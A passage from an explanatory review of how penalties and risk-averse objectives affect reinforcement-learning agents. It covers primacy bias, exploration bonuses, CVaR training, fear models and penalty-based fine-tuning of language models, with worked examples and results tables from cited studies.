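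The low Q-values alone are not conclusive evidence. An agent that paces near the start and rarely reaches the goal will receive little reward, so low estimates are partly accurate for its behavior. The comparison between the two agents is stronger evidence because both had the same reward. Information that helped the network distinguish dangerous squares from safe ones was enough to stop the pacing.

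A designer usually can't supply such distances, so Mani and colleagues had the agent learn them. After each episode, their method labels every state with the number of steps that passed before a failure. If no failure followed, the state gets the maximum label, 40 or 80 steps depending on the task. A second network learns to predict these labels, and the agent receives the predictions as an extra input. The table shows the effect on constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an algorithm that maximises reward while trying to keep the expected cost of failures below a limit.

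| Task | Measure | CPO | CPO with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | Return | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| | Failures during training | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Driving in traffic | Success rate | 9% | 47% |
| | Total cost of collisions in training | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| Reaching a goal among hazards | Return | 6.25 | 11.63 |
| Pressing the right buttons | Return | 0.91 | 2.21 |

The agents with the extra input completed more of the task and also had fewer failures in training, which suggests that the other agents' caution did not make them safer. Each average comes from five runs, and some of the results vary widely between runs. The 47% success rate, for example, has a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

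Some of the gain probably came from something other than reducing the agent's pessimism. In the goal-reaching task, the predictions raised the return from about 6.5 to 11.6 when the agent received laser distance readings, and from 2.5 to 8.1 when it received camera images. The relative gain was larger with images, where hazards are harder to recognise. The predictions may therefore have helped mainly by compensating for poor perception, which would improve an agent's performance even if it had never become too cautious.

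### Primacy bias

An agent can also hold on to early lessons after it has collected the data to correct them. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines primacy bias as a tendency to overfit to early experience in a way that damages later learning. A network overfits when it fits the examples it has seen so closely that it handles new ones badly.

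One cause is the replay buffer, a store of past experience that many algorithms repeatedly sample for training. If an agent keeps every experience and trains on 256 randomly drawn examples after each step, then over a million steps it will train on an experience from step 100 about 2,360 times, and on one from step 500,000 about 180 times. It trains on the older experience about thirteen times as often, although it gathered that experience when it knew almost nothing.

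Nikishin and colleagues tested an extreme case with a simulated four-legged robot that learns to run. They let the agent collect 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on only that data, and then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million more steps.

In a second experiment, training with nine updates per step made an agent perform badly. A new agent with fresh networks was then given all the data the first had collected. It learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The original agent had therefore collected good enough data but was unable to learn from it.

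This failure differs from the hot stove effect, in which the agent lacks the data it needs. It doesn't require penalties, since the rewards in this running task never fall below zero. With penalties, though, the two failures can occur together. If an agent's first hundred experiences are mostly falls or collisions, it overfits to them and then avoids the situations that would provide better data.

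Mani and colleagues suspect that this happened to the robot hand with the pen. They trained it with CPO under increasingly strict limits on the cost of failure. Dropping the pen has a cost of 1 and can happen only once per episode, so a limit of 0.01 allows a drop in one episode out of a hundred. As the limit fell, the hand dropped the pen less often but also turned it less well. At 0.01, it learned nothing about the task and didn't move. The results don't show whether early penalties or the limit itself caused this. If the hand couldn't learn to turn the pen without dropping it in more than one episode in a hundred, holding still was the best it could do within the limit.

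As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues propose resetting some or all of the agent's network weights at intervals while keeping the stored experience. After a reset, the agent does worse for a few thousand steps, then relearns from a much broader set of data than it had at the beginning. On simulated robot tasks, resets raised one algorithm's typical score from 501 to 656 and another's from 569 to 762.

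Resets are less attractive when failures are harmful. In Island Navigation, Mani and colleagues found that an agent with resets had many more failures during training and did not perform significantly better. A reset erases what the network has learned about the water along with its excessive caution. The stored data also cannot help an agent that has never found the reward. In MysteryPath, an agent that stays still has no example of reaching the goal in its memory, so a fresh network would have to find the goal by exploring.

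### Exploration bonuses and other ways back

Penalty curricula and optimistic starting estimates are meant to keep an agent from giving up on exploration. An exploration bonus also gives it a reason to leave a safe region. Malegaonkar and colleagues tested two such bonuses, E3B and NovelD. E3B gives a bonus on every step, based on how much the current observation differs from the others in the same episode. NovelD gives one when the agent moves to a less familiar observation, but only on its first visit to that observation in the episode. The table gives the success rates in MysteryPath.

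| Network | No penalty, no bonus | Penalty, no bonus | Penalty and E3B | Penalty and NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% | 0% | 17% | 13% |
| LSTM | 14% | 0% | 17% | 13% |
| RetNet | 16% | 0% | 55% | 57% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 0% | 58% | 59% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 0% | 31% | 25% |
| No memory | 6% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Either bonus brought every network with memory back to roughly its original level or well above it. In the runs for which the paper gives timings, agents with a bonus first reached the goal after between 337 and 9,376 steps, while agents without one had still not reached it after 20 million. The bonus didn't help the network without memory, because it couldn't remember the safe squares it found. The agents also kept making mistakes, and GatedDeltaNet took about seven false steps per episode, which it needed to find the path.

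NovelD's bonus may still have worked by outweighing the penalty for false steps, although it averaged only 0.3 times that penalty. The average covers every step, but the agent receives the penalty only when it leaves the path. The penalties for seven false steps total about 0.05, while the average bonus adds up to about 0.3 over 128 steps, so exploring could have produced a net positive reward before the agent ever reached the goal.

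Bonuses can also hurt performance. When Malegaonkar and colleagues roughly tripled the E3B bonus in the version without penalties, both networks they tested fell to zero success, though they ran each only once, for 5 million steps. E3B also lowered the average success of the networks with memory from 49% to 39% in a version that rewarded each step of progress along the path, where agents already had a good reason to move forward and little to gain from a reward for looking elsewhere.

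For a long time, exploration bonuses were not enough in Pitfall! either. Ecoffet and colleagues report that no agent using one had scored above zero under the usual test conditions without human demonstrations. They suggest two reasons. First, an agent uses up the novelty bonus as it explores, so if it leaves a promising area, it may find no bonus left to lead it back. Second, when an agent tries to return to a distant place, the random actions it usually takes on the way can stop it from getting there.

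*Fast Exploration with Simplified Models and Approximately Optimistic Planning* (2018) reports an early exception, a positive score for an agent that planned with a model of the objects in the game. The researchers extracted those objects from the console's memory and the screen, so the agent didn't have to learn to recognise them.

Go-Explore, an algorithm by Ecoffet and colleagues, keeps an archive of the places it has reached and how it got there. It picks a place from the archive, returns to it without random actions, explores from there and adds whatever it finds. It can return to a place even if it loses a few points on the way, so the penalties that kept other agents near the start affect where it searches much less. Once it has found high-scoring routes, a neural network learns to reproduce them under less predictable conditions. Go-Explore averaged 59,494 points in Pitfall!, with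 a best score of 107,363. Human scores quoted in the 2018 study range from 3,662 to 47,821.

Go-Explore could restore the game to an earlier state during training, and for Pitfall! the researchers supplied code that extracted the character's position and room from the screen. *Never Give Up* (2020) describes an agent that, to its authors' knowledge, was the first to score in Pitfall! without demonstrations, hand-made features or control over the game's state. The agent used a novelty reward designed to keep it exploring throughout training.

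Unlike a game character, a robot hand wears out, so Huang and colleagues needed a bonus that would bring the hand back into contact with the block without encouraging it to hit hard. A general curiosity bonus, which rewarded the hand for movements whose results it predicted badly, didn't achieve this. Without an impact penalty, the hardest impact in a trial was typically between 5 and 15 N. With the penalty, impacts fell to between 0 and 5 N, but the hand mostly explored unusual finger positions, seldom touched the block and didn't learn to press it.

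What worked was curiosity about the penalty. Five networks learned to predict the impact penalty, and the agent earned a bonus for contacts whose penalty they predicted poorly. If p is the size of the penalty, the bonus and the penalty together come to

a × (surprise) − (1 − a) × p

Here *a* is close to 1 for small penalties and close to 0 for large ones, so a light touch earns nearly the full surprise reward, while a hard blow brings nearly the full penalty. With this bonus, simulated hands learned to press the block about as quickly as those with no impact penalty, and they pressed it more gently. They also learned to press the fragile block.

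The formula rewards curiosity, but it also cancels most of the penalty for a light touch. A 1 N increase in force normally incurs a penalty of 0.12, and at a typical setting the bonus cancels about 98% of that. Huang and colleagues say the bonus was partly meant to soften the penalty, but they didn't test an agent that received this reduction without the surprise reward. Some of the success may therefore have come from the smaller penalty rather than from curiosity. On the physical hand, with three training runs per method, the same bonus again gave the most consistent results with the fragile block.

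## Risk-averse policies and deliberate caution

An agent that stops exploring too early would choose differently with more experience, but other agents keep choosing the safer option however much experience they have. They may do so because the possible loss is large enough to make the gamble bad on average, or because they are allowing for their own random mistakes. An agent's objective may also give extra weight to bad outcomes, which is the only one of these reasons that makes it risk-averse.

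### Caution in agents that maximise the average

The gamble in the hot stove example pays +3 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise, for an average of +0.7. A risk-neutral agent compares options only by their average return. The wins contribute 2.7 to the average, so the gamble is worth taking until the loss reaches 27. With a loss of 28, the average is −0.1 and the agent refuses. If the win then rises to 3.2, the average is positive again and the agent accepts.

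Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* contains the standard example of an agent that allows for its own mistakes. In their cliff-walking task, the agent crosses a grid with four rows and twelve columns. The start and the goal are at opposite ends of the bottom row, and a cliff fills the ten squares between them. Each move gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The route along the edge takes 13 moves, and the route furthest from it takes 17.

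The agent picks a random action 10% of the time, so on each of the ten squares beside the cliff it has a 2.5% chance of stepping off. It therefore falls on about 22% of its attempts to walk along the edge. These falls lose it at least 22 points per attempt on average, and the shorter route saves only four.

Whether an agent takes this into account depends on its learning rule. Q-learning assumes that the agent will make the best possible move next. SARSA, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, moves its estimate towards a target based on the move that the agent really makes next, including random ones:

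r + γ Q(next state, action taken there)

Suppose that on the next square, stepping off the cliff is worth −110 and every other action is worth −10. Q-learning assigns that square a value of −10, while SARSA assigns it, on average, 0.975 × (−10) + 0.025 × (−110) = −12.5. The difference builds up along the edge, so SARSA learns a route further from the cliff.

In Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking experiment, the Q-learning and SARSA agents face the same penalty of −100 for falling off the cliff and differ only in their learning rules. Q-learning learns the route along the edge, which is best for an agent that makes no random moves, but it keeps falling off during training because it still makes them. SARSA learns a detour and therefore collects more reward per episode. This doesn't make SARSA risk-averse, since the detour has the higher average return for an agent that acts at random one time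 in ten. If the share of random moves shrinks gradually to zero, both methods learn the edge route.

### Objectives that give bad outcomes extra weight

A popular risk-averse objective is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst share α of episodes:

CVaR = average of R over episodes in which R ≤ q

Here R is the return of an episode, and q is the cut-off below which the worst fraction α of returns lie. When α = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average return. For a single gamble that returns either +3 or −20, the worst 10% of outcomes are all −20, so CVaR at α = 10% is −20. The table compares this gamble with a safe option that always returns 0.

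| Share of outcomes counted (α) | CVaR of the gamble | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.7 | Gamble |
| 80% | +0.125 | Gamble |
| 50% | −1.6 | Safe option |
| 20% | −8.5 | Safe option |
| 10% | −20 | Safe option |

At α = 10%, the agent would refuse even if the win were 3,000, because no win falls within the worst tenth of outcomes. Refusing is optimal under this objective, so further experience won't change that choice. But CVaR applies to whole episodes, so the agent's choice can depend on how many gambles an episode contains. If it had to take either 1,000 of these gambles or none, the worst tenth of totals would average about +320, so the agent would accept.

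A learner can also become risk-averse because it reacts more strongly to bad surprises than to good ones. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, developed versions of standard algorithms that work this way and proved that they converge. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple form of the rule. After each outcome, the estimate V changes by

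η₊ × δ if δ ≥ 0, or η₋ × δ if δ < 0

where δ is the outcome minus V, and η₊ and η₋ are separate learning rates for good and bad surprises.

For the gamble, V settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

0.9 × η₊ × (3 − V) = 0.1 × η₋ × (V + 20)

With equal learning rates, V settles at 0.7, the gamble's true average. If η₋ is twice η₊, V settles at about −1.2 and the agent prefers the safe option. A ratio of 1.35 already brings V down to zero. This isn't the hot stove effect, because the agent may have tried the gamble thousands of times. If the gamble always paid exactly 0.7, V would reach 0.7 whatever the two rates were, and the agent would take it.

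*Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves that this kind of learning converges to an expectile, a type of average that weights outcomes above and below it differently. It also cites a 2004 study in which people with Parkinson's disease, whose brains are short of dopamine, learned more from negative outcomes when off their medication and more from positive ones when on it. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) passes the prediction error through a utility function, which can treat gains and losses differently. The resulting model fitted people's choices significantly better than ordinary Q-learning.

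### Why training on the worst episodes can hide good strategies

Training with a risk-averse objective can produce a policy that is too cautious even by that objective. The usual way to train for CVaR is to run a batch of episodes, keep only the worst fraction α, and adjust the policy to improve those. With α = 5%, a batch of 400 episodes leaves 20 to learn from, and these are the least likely to contain a good strategy.

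*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls the result "blindness to success" and demonstrates it in a maze where the agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, up to 32. The shortest route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. This route has the best average return, but a longer route that avoids the guard has a better CVaR.

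The agent trained with the standard method learned neither route. During training, it took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5%, so the method never used them to update the policy. In most training steps, the worst episodes had reached neither the guard nor the goal, and all returned −32. The method weights each episode by how far its return lies below the 5% cut-off, so when the worst returns are all equal, every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change.

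Greenberg and colleagues prove that more updates are unlikely to help. If α is 5%, a batch has 400 episodes and the worst quarter of possible returns are identical, the chance of the agent learning anything in a million updates is below one in ten million. Such an agent has taken the long route many times without learning from it, rather than rejecting it as too risky.

The remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. It starts with α at 100%, so that the agent learns from every episode, and lowers α to its target over the first 80% of training. It also makes difficult conditions more common in training, such as a guard who appears more often and charges more. In the maze, the agent learned to take the shortcut when α was lowered gradually without the added difficult conditions, and it still ignored successful episodes when only the difficult conditions were added. With both parts, it learned the long route.

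CeSoR also did better in two other tasks. In a driving game, where a car has to follow an erratic leader closely without hitting it, CeSoR's cost in the worst 1% of episodes was 28% lower than the other methods'. The standard CVaR method did worse on this measure than an agent trained only for average return. In a task where the agent allocated servers to user requests, the standard CVaR agent always kept eight servers running. CeSoR normally ran five and added more when demand rose, so it handled the peaks without paying for as many servers. CeSoR requires some control over the training conditions, which a designer may not have outside a simulator.

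Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement in *Return Capping*. They keep every episode but count any return above a cap as equal to the cap, so the agent can learn from successful episodes without giving exceptionally lucky ones more weight than good ones. They prove that this leads to the same best policy as CVaR if the cap equals the best policy's own cut-off q. Since this cut-off is usually unknown, they estimate it during training.

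One test was a betting game in which the agent started with 16 tokens and made six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning the amount staked. The objective was the average of the worst 20% of episodes. The standard method learned to bet almost nothing and scored close to zero, while return capping did better. An agent that always bet an eighth of its tokens would gain about 1.2 tokens on average even in its worst 20% of episodes, so the standard method's policy was too cautious even for the risk-averse objective, which makes it a failure of training.

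In a harder version of the guarded maze, where the step penalty continued for the whole episode, Mead and colleagues ran each method six times:

| Method | Long, safe route | Shortcut | Never reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR training | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| CVaR training with PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The results depended heavily on the cap's minimum value. In the mazes, when this minimum was high, agents took the shortcut, which is simpler to learn, and never discovered the safe route.

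Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, supplement the CVaR objective with a second objective that estimates individual points in the distribution of returns and can learn from every episode. In their maze, their method converged quickly on the safe route, while return capping did so in only some of its ten runs. They set the cap to its theoretically correct value, which had worked poorly in Mead and colleagues' own mazes, so the comparison may understate how well return capping can perform. In a lunar landing task where one side of the ground gave an unpredictable reward, only Luo and Delage's agent landed on the other side nearly every time.

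Some common robot tasks were left out because agents could earn high returns in them while wandering near their starting point. In these tasks, an observer can't easily tell whether an agent is avoiding risk or just making no progress.

### How large a penalty needs to be

A designer can also get safe behaviour from a risk-neutral agent by making the penalty large enough, just as a loss above 27 makes the gamble not worth taking. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for the smallest penalty that guarantees safety. By a safe policy they mean one that minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, whatever the other rewards are. Their answer is to set the reward for an unsafe ending just below

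(R_min − R_max) × D / C

or below R_min, if that is lower. R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. D is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish an episode, among policies that always finish eventually. C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely, from 0 for no effect to 1 for complete control. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, D is 20 and C is 1, the threshold is −20. If C is 0.5, it is −40.

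The penalty has to grow with D for the same reason that a larger map made the pit more attractive.

The paper's further claim that any smaller penalty leaves the optimal policy unsafe is too strong. An agent right next to its goal may need no penalty to avoid a distant hazard, and even in the paper's own four-state example, a smaller penalty was sometimes enough. The formula therefore gives a safe upper bound on the penalty each task requires, not the exact value.

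Nangue Tasse and colleagues measured the trade-off between safety and learning speed in a gridworld with lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice on a quarter of moves. They tried rewards from −5 to 0 for entering the lava. With small penalties, the learned policies often ended in the lava. Large penalties slowed learning, so a designer who picks a very large one to be safe also lengthens training.

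D and C are hard to measure, so in practice the agent estimates the penalty from the gap between its highest and lowest value estimates. In a simulated robot task where any collision ended the episode, this method greatly reduced the failure rate compared with three standard methods, two of which constrain failures directly. It also earned lower returns, partly because the task rewarded movement towards the goal and the robot took longer, more cautious routes. The method covers only unsafe states that end the episode, and it treats all of them as equally bad.

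### When avoiding the unknown is sound

When a mistake is permanent, trying an unfamiliar action to see what it does may be the worst way to learn. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent for such cases. The agent considers many possible models of the world and updates the probability of each as evidence arrives. It selects models from the most probable down until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then picks the policy with the highest average return in whichever of those models is worst for that policy.

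Suppose there are three models, and the agent is choosing between an unfamiliar action and a familiar one.

| Model | Probability | Value of the unfamiliar action | Value of the familiar action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 30% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 0.5 |

The unfamiliar action has the higher average value, 0.78. With β = 85%, the agent considers only A and B, where that action is worth at least 0.8, so it takes the unfamiliar action. With β = 95%, it also considers C, where the unfamiliar action is worth nothing, so it chooses the familiar one. All rewards in this framework lie between 0 and 1, so the agent's caution doesn't come from negative rewards.

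A pessimistic agent would rarely explore, and it could stay ignorant for the same reason as the learner that abandons a gamble. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent lets the mentor choose when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every option is worth zero in the worst case. They prove three main results:

- In the long run, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's.
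- The probability that it asks the mentor for help falls to zero.
- If β is high enough, the agent will probably never cause an event that hasn't happened before, although the mentor still might.

The proof of the last result uses an imaginary world that matches the real one until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Before the event, no evidence can distinguish the two. If β is high enough for the agent to consider this imaginary world, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The designer doesn't need to describe the event or know that it would be bad.

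β may need to be very close to 100%. The probability that the agent ever causes the event is at most (1 − β) divided by the probability it initially assigned to the imaginary world. If that initial probability was one in a thousand, β = 99% guarantees nothing, while β = 99.999% limits the risk to 1%.

The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are among the possibilities the agent considers, and that the rewards it receives never fall below some positive number. The agent must also be able to compute, within set limits on time and memory, whether the event has happened. No practical algorithm exists for complex environments, and the performance results do not show how long the agent needs to match the mentor. Cohen and Hutter also cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

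The agent's caution also applies to useful events that have never happened before, because the proof covers good and bad events alike. The agent can still improve on its mentor in familiar situations. If the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 0.5, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Both actions have precedents, so pessimism doesn't prevent the agent from preferring the better one.

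### Agents that forget what to avoid

Heavy penalties also may not keep an agent cautious. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed that DQN agents can learn to avoid a disaster, forget about it and repeat it. Once an agent behaves safely, nearly all its new experience is safe, so examples of the disaster drop out of its stored data or become a tiny fraction of it, and its value estimates for the disaster states drift. A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because it has no effect once the agent stops training on the examples that contain it.

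Nikishin and colleagues' agents overfitted to their earliest experience, which is the opposite of forgetting it. A neural network can therefore give old failures too much weight or too little, depending on what it keeps training on. A table-based learner doesn't forget in this way because it stores each estimate separately.

Lipton and colleagues built a simple game to demonstrate the problem. A player on a hill moves left or right, earns more reward the higher it stands, and falls off if it goes past the top. A DQN agent quickly learned to turn back near the edge. With further training it went back to moving right everywhere, and it kept falling off periodically for as long as it trained.

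Their remedy adds a second network, which they call a fear model. It predicts the probability F that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. The model trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, and it keeps the dangerous ones permanently, which is feasible because catastrophes are rare. Ignoring discounting, the target for Q-learning becomes

r + max Q(next state, next action) − λF(next state)

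where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the hill game λ was 40, so a 30% predicted chance of catastrophe subtracted 12 from the target, when the highest reward for a step was 1. All the agents with a fear model stopped falling off within 14 episodes.

The warning also had to come early enough. *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, reports results for Cart-Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Ordinary DQN agents typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes, while the better runs with a fear model had a few hundred. In unsuccessful runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves, when the agent could no longer save the pole. In successful runs, it often gave probabilities of danger between 0.1 and 0.5, which let the agent distinguish mild danger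 from imminent failure.

Training more often on stored examples of catastrophes didn't help, and neither did a variant of SARSA. Although SARSA accounts for the agent's own random moves, the agent can still forget which states lead to catastrophe.

Lipton and colleagues prove that an accurate fear model reduces average reward only slightly if good policies rarely go near danger. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time near danger, a penalty of strength λ lowers the agent's average reward per step by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 2%, that is 0.01. With λ = 40 it is 0.8, so the agent could lose most of the available reward. A strong penalty is therefore safe only for tasks in which the best policy almost never approaches danger.

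They also tested the method on three Atari games, with λ = 0.5 and each lost life counted as a catastrophe:

| Game | Reward with the fear model | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Higher | About the same |
| Asteroids | Higher | Fewer |
| Freeway | Learned to score, while the ordinary agent scored zero | Fewer |

In Seaquest, the agents with a fear model lost fewer lives early on, then played in a way that lost more lives but scored more points.

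The most surprising result is from Freeway, where the player controls a chicken that scores only by crossing a busy road. The agent with the extra penalty learned to cross, even though staying on the kerb would have avoided every car, and the agent without it never scored. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the fear model's more frequent feedback. Another possible reason is that an untrained fear model gives similar predictions everywhere, so its penalty may at first have acted like a uniform one and encouraged the agent to explore.

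## Penalties in the training of language models

Language models usually learn from rewards through policy gradient methods, so penalising one answer shifts probability to others. Whether the model's output becomes narrower or more varied depends largely on how likely the penalised answer was before the penalty.

Much of this training uses questions that a program can mark, such as maths problems. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In one common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one answer in four is right, and right answers receive 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25. The right answer then counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25, so wrong answers are penalised even though no reward is negative.

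### How a penalty moves probability

A language model gives each option a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Raising a logit by x multiplies that option's weight by eˣ, after which the model rescales all the weights to sum to one. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, give the update that follows one sampled answer:

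change in the sampled answer's logit = ηA(1 − p)

change in any other answer's logit = −ηAp

Here p is the probability of the answer whose logit is changing, η is the step size, and A is positive for a reward and negative for a penalty. Suppose a model has three possible answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table shows the result of one update with η = 1 and A = +1 or −1.

| Update | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Spread |
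|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| Penalise the first | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 | Wider |
| Penalise the second | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 | Narrower |
| Penalise the third | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 | Narrower |
| Reward the first | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.07 | Narrower |
| Reward the third | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 | Wider |

Penalising the first answer lowers its logit by 0.4 and raises the second's by 0.3 and the third's by 0.1, which makes the first two answers equally likely. Penalising the third answer raises the first's logit by 0.6 and the second's by only 0.3. The second answer loses probability even though its logit rises, because the first's rises more. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* uses the term "squeezing effect" for the way a penalty on an unlikely answer moves probability to the answer that was already the most likely. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single words to whole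 sequences.

If every answer incurs the same penalty, the changes to each answer's logit cancel out on average. For example, the logit of an answer that the model gives 60% of the time falls by 0.4 when the model gives that answer and rises by 0.6 when it doesn't.

A model gives its likely answers most often, so penalties for mistakes tend to fall on those answers and spread probability over more answers. *EntroPIC* (2025) proves a version of this for rewards that take only two values and are centred to average zero. Under these conditions, training only on right answers lowers the entropy of the model's choices, and training only on wrong answers raises it.

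### Learning only from wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested how well a model can learn from penalties alone. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with each model writing eight answers per problem. One version of the training used only the right answers, with a reward of +1, and another used only the wrong answers, with a reward of −1.

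The table gives the paper's pass@k results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and two sets of competition problems. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 shows whether the model can find a right answer, even if it rarely does. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, but one that has settled on a single wrong approach won't.

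| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% | 41.0% | 100% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 62.6% | 92.5% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 100% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 97.5% |

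The model trained only with penalties became almost as accurate as the one trained with GRPO and could still solve the full range of problems that the untrained model could. Training only with rewards also raised accuracy, but the resulting model could not solve some of those problems even with 256 attempts. The MATH figures are the most reliable. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 53.3% and 46.7% is two problems.

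Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its step-by-step thinking mode switched off. Training with penalties alone brought its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for GRPO. Training with rewards alone did not improve the model.

A model trained purely on penalties did not learn to do nothing, partly because any reply that wasn't correct was penalized, including one that gave no answer. The model also started with useful knowledge. Zhu and colleagues explain that a penalty moves probability to alternatives that were already plausible under the model, and that learning stops on a problem once the model no longer gets it wrong.

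Their formula also multiplies each change by the probability of the sampled word. In the three-answer example, penalising the third answer would then lower its logit by 0.09 instead of 0.9. Penalties on rare mistakes narrow the spread, but with this formula they would have very little effect.

Zhu and colleagues got their best overall results by training on both right and wrong answers and multiplying the rewards for right ones by 0.1. This gave 76.6% at pass@1 and 96.7% at pass@256 on MATH.

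### The case for learning only from right answers

Xu and Fang (2026), in *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts*, argue against penalising wrong answers. A hard problem has a vast number of wrong answers, so penalising the few that a model writes rules out very little. Grading answers only as right or wrong also penalises a small slip in the last line as heavily as nonsense. Because probabilities sum to one, reinforcing right answers already makes wrong ones less likely.

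Positive-only policy optimisation (POPO) discards wrong answers. With Qwen-Math-7B, it scored 36.67% on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 (eleven correct), compared with 30.00% (nine correct) for GRPO. Averaged over five sets of problems, POPO scored 63.1%, GRPO 61.2% and the best GRPO variant 62.2%. With a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on a stronger reasoning model's answers, POPO and the best GRPO variant tied at 66.2%.

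These results don't refute Zhu and colleagues, because they are all pass@8 scores, and the drawback of learning only from right answers was clearest with many more attempts. Dropping the penalties also can't fully explain the results. POPO includes an entropy bonus, which directly counteracts the narrowing that rewards for right answers tend to cause, and it keeps the model close to a slowly changing copy of itself. When Xu and Fang trained a smaller model without the slow updating of that copy, its average over AIME 2025 and a set of olympiad problems fell from 37.3% to 30.9%.

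Another version included wrong answers and did worse. But it reinforced the wrong answers along with the right ones, so it doesn't test whether penalties help.

### Why both kinds of answer matter

The study that best reconciles the two is by Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They repeated the comparison on three models and found that the result depends on the model:

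- Qwen2.5-7B-Math improved with either kind of answer alone, though less than with both.
- A distilled model, which had learned from a stronger model's reasoning, got worse with either kind alone.
- Qwen3-8B-Base learned from right answers alone to guess without working through the problem. With wrong answers alone it made no steady progress, and it eventually produced garbled text.

Training with penalties alone can produce garbled text because penalties keep moving probability away from likely words, and without rewards for right answers, nothing ensures that it moves to useful ones. Zhu and colleagues' best evidence that a model can learn from penalties alone comes from a maths model that could already produce plausible alternatives.

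Tang and colleagues then changed the weight of individual words according to how likely the model was to write them. As in the three-answer example, stronger penalties raised entropy when applied to likely words and lowered it when applied to unlikely ones, and rewards had the opposite effects. *EAPO* (2026) reports the same overall pattern in open-ended question answering, where entropy dropped quickly in a model trained only on good answers and stayed higher in one trained only on bad ones.

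The balance between rewards and penalties mattered more than their absolute size. Doubling the weight of rewards had much the same effect as halving the weight of penalties. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, validation results were best when penalties had twice the weight of rewards. Tang and colleagues write that too much weight on penalties makes a model "overly cautious", but the model they describe is almost the opposite of an agent that paces between two squares, because it writes longer answers and tries more varied approaches, though it learns slowly.

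More variety is not always better. Zhang and colleagues trained one model only on updates that raise entropy and another only on those that lower it. The first kept exploring but earned less reward, while the second improved early and then stopped finding new approaches.

### Penalties for agents that act step by step

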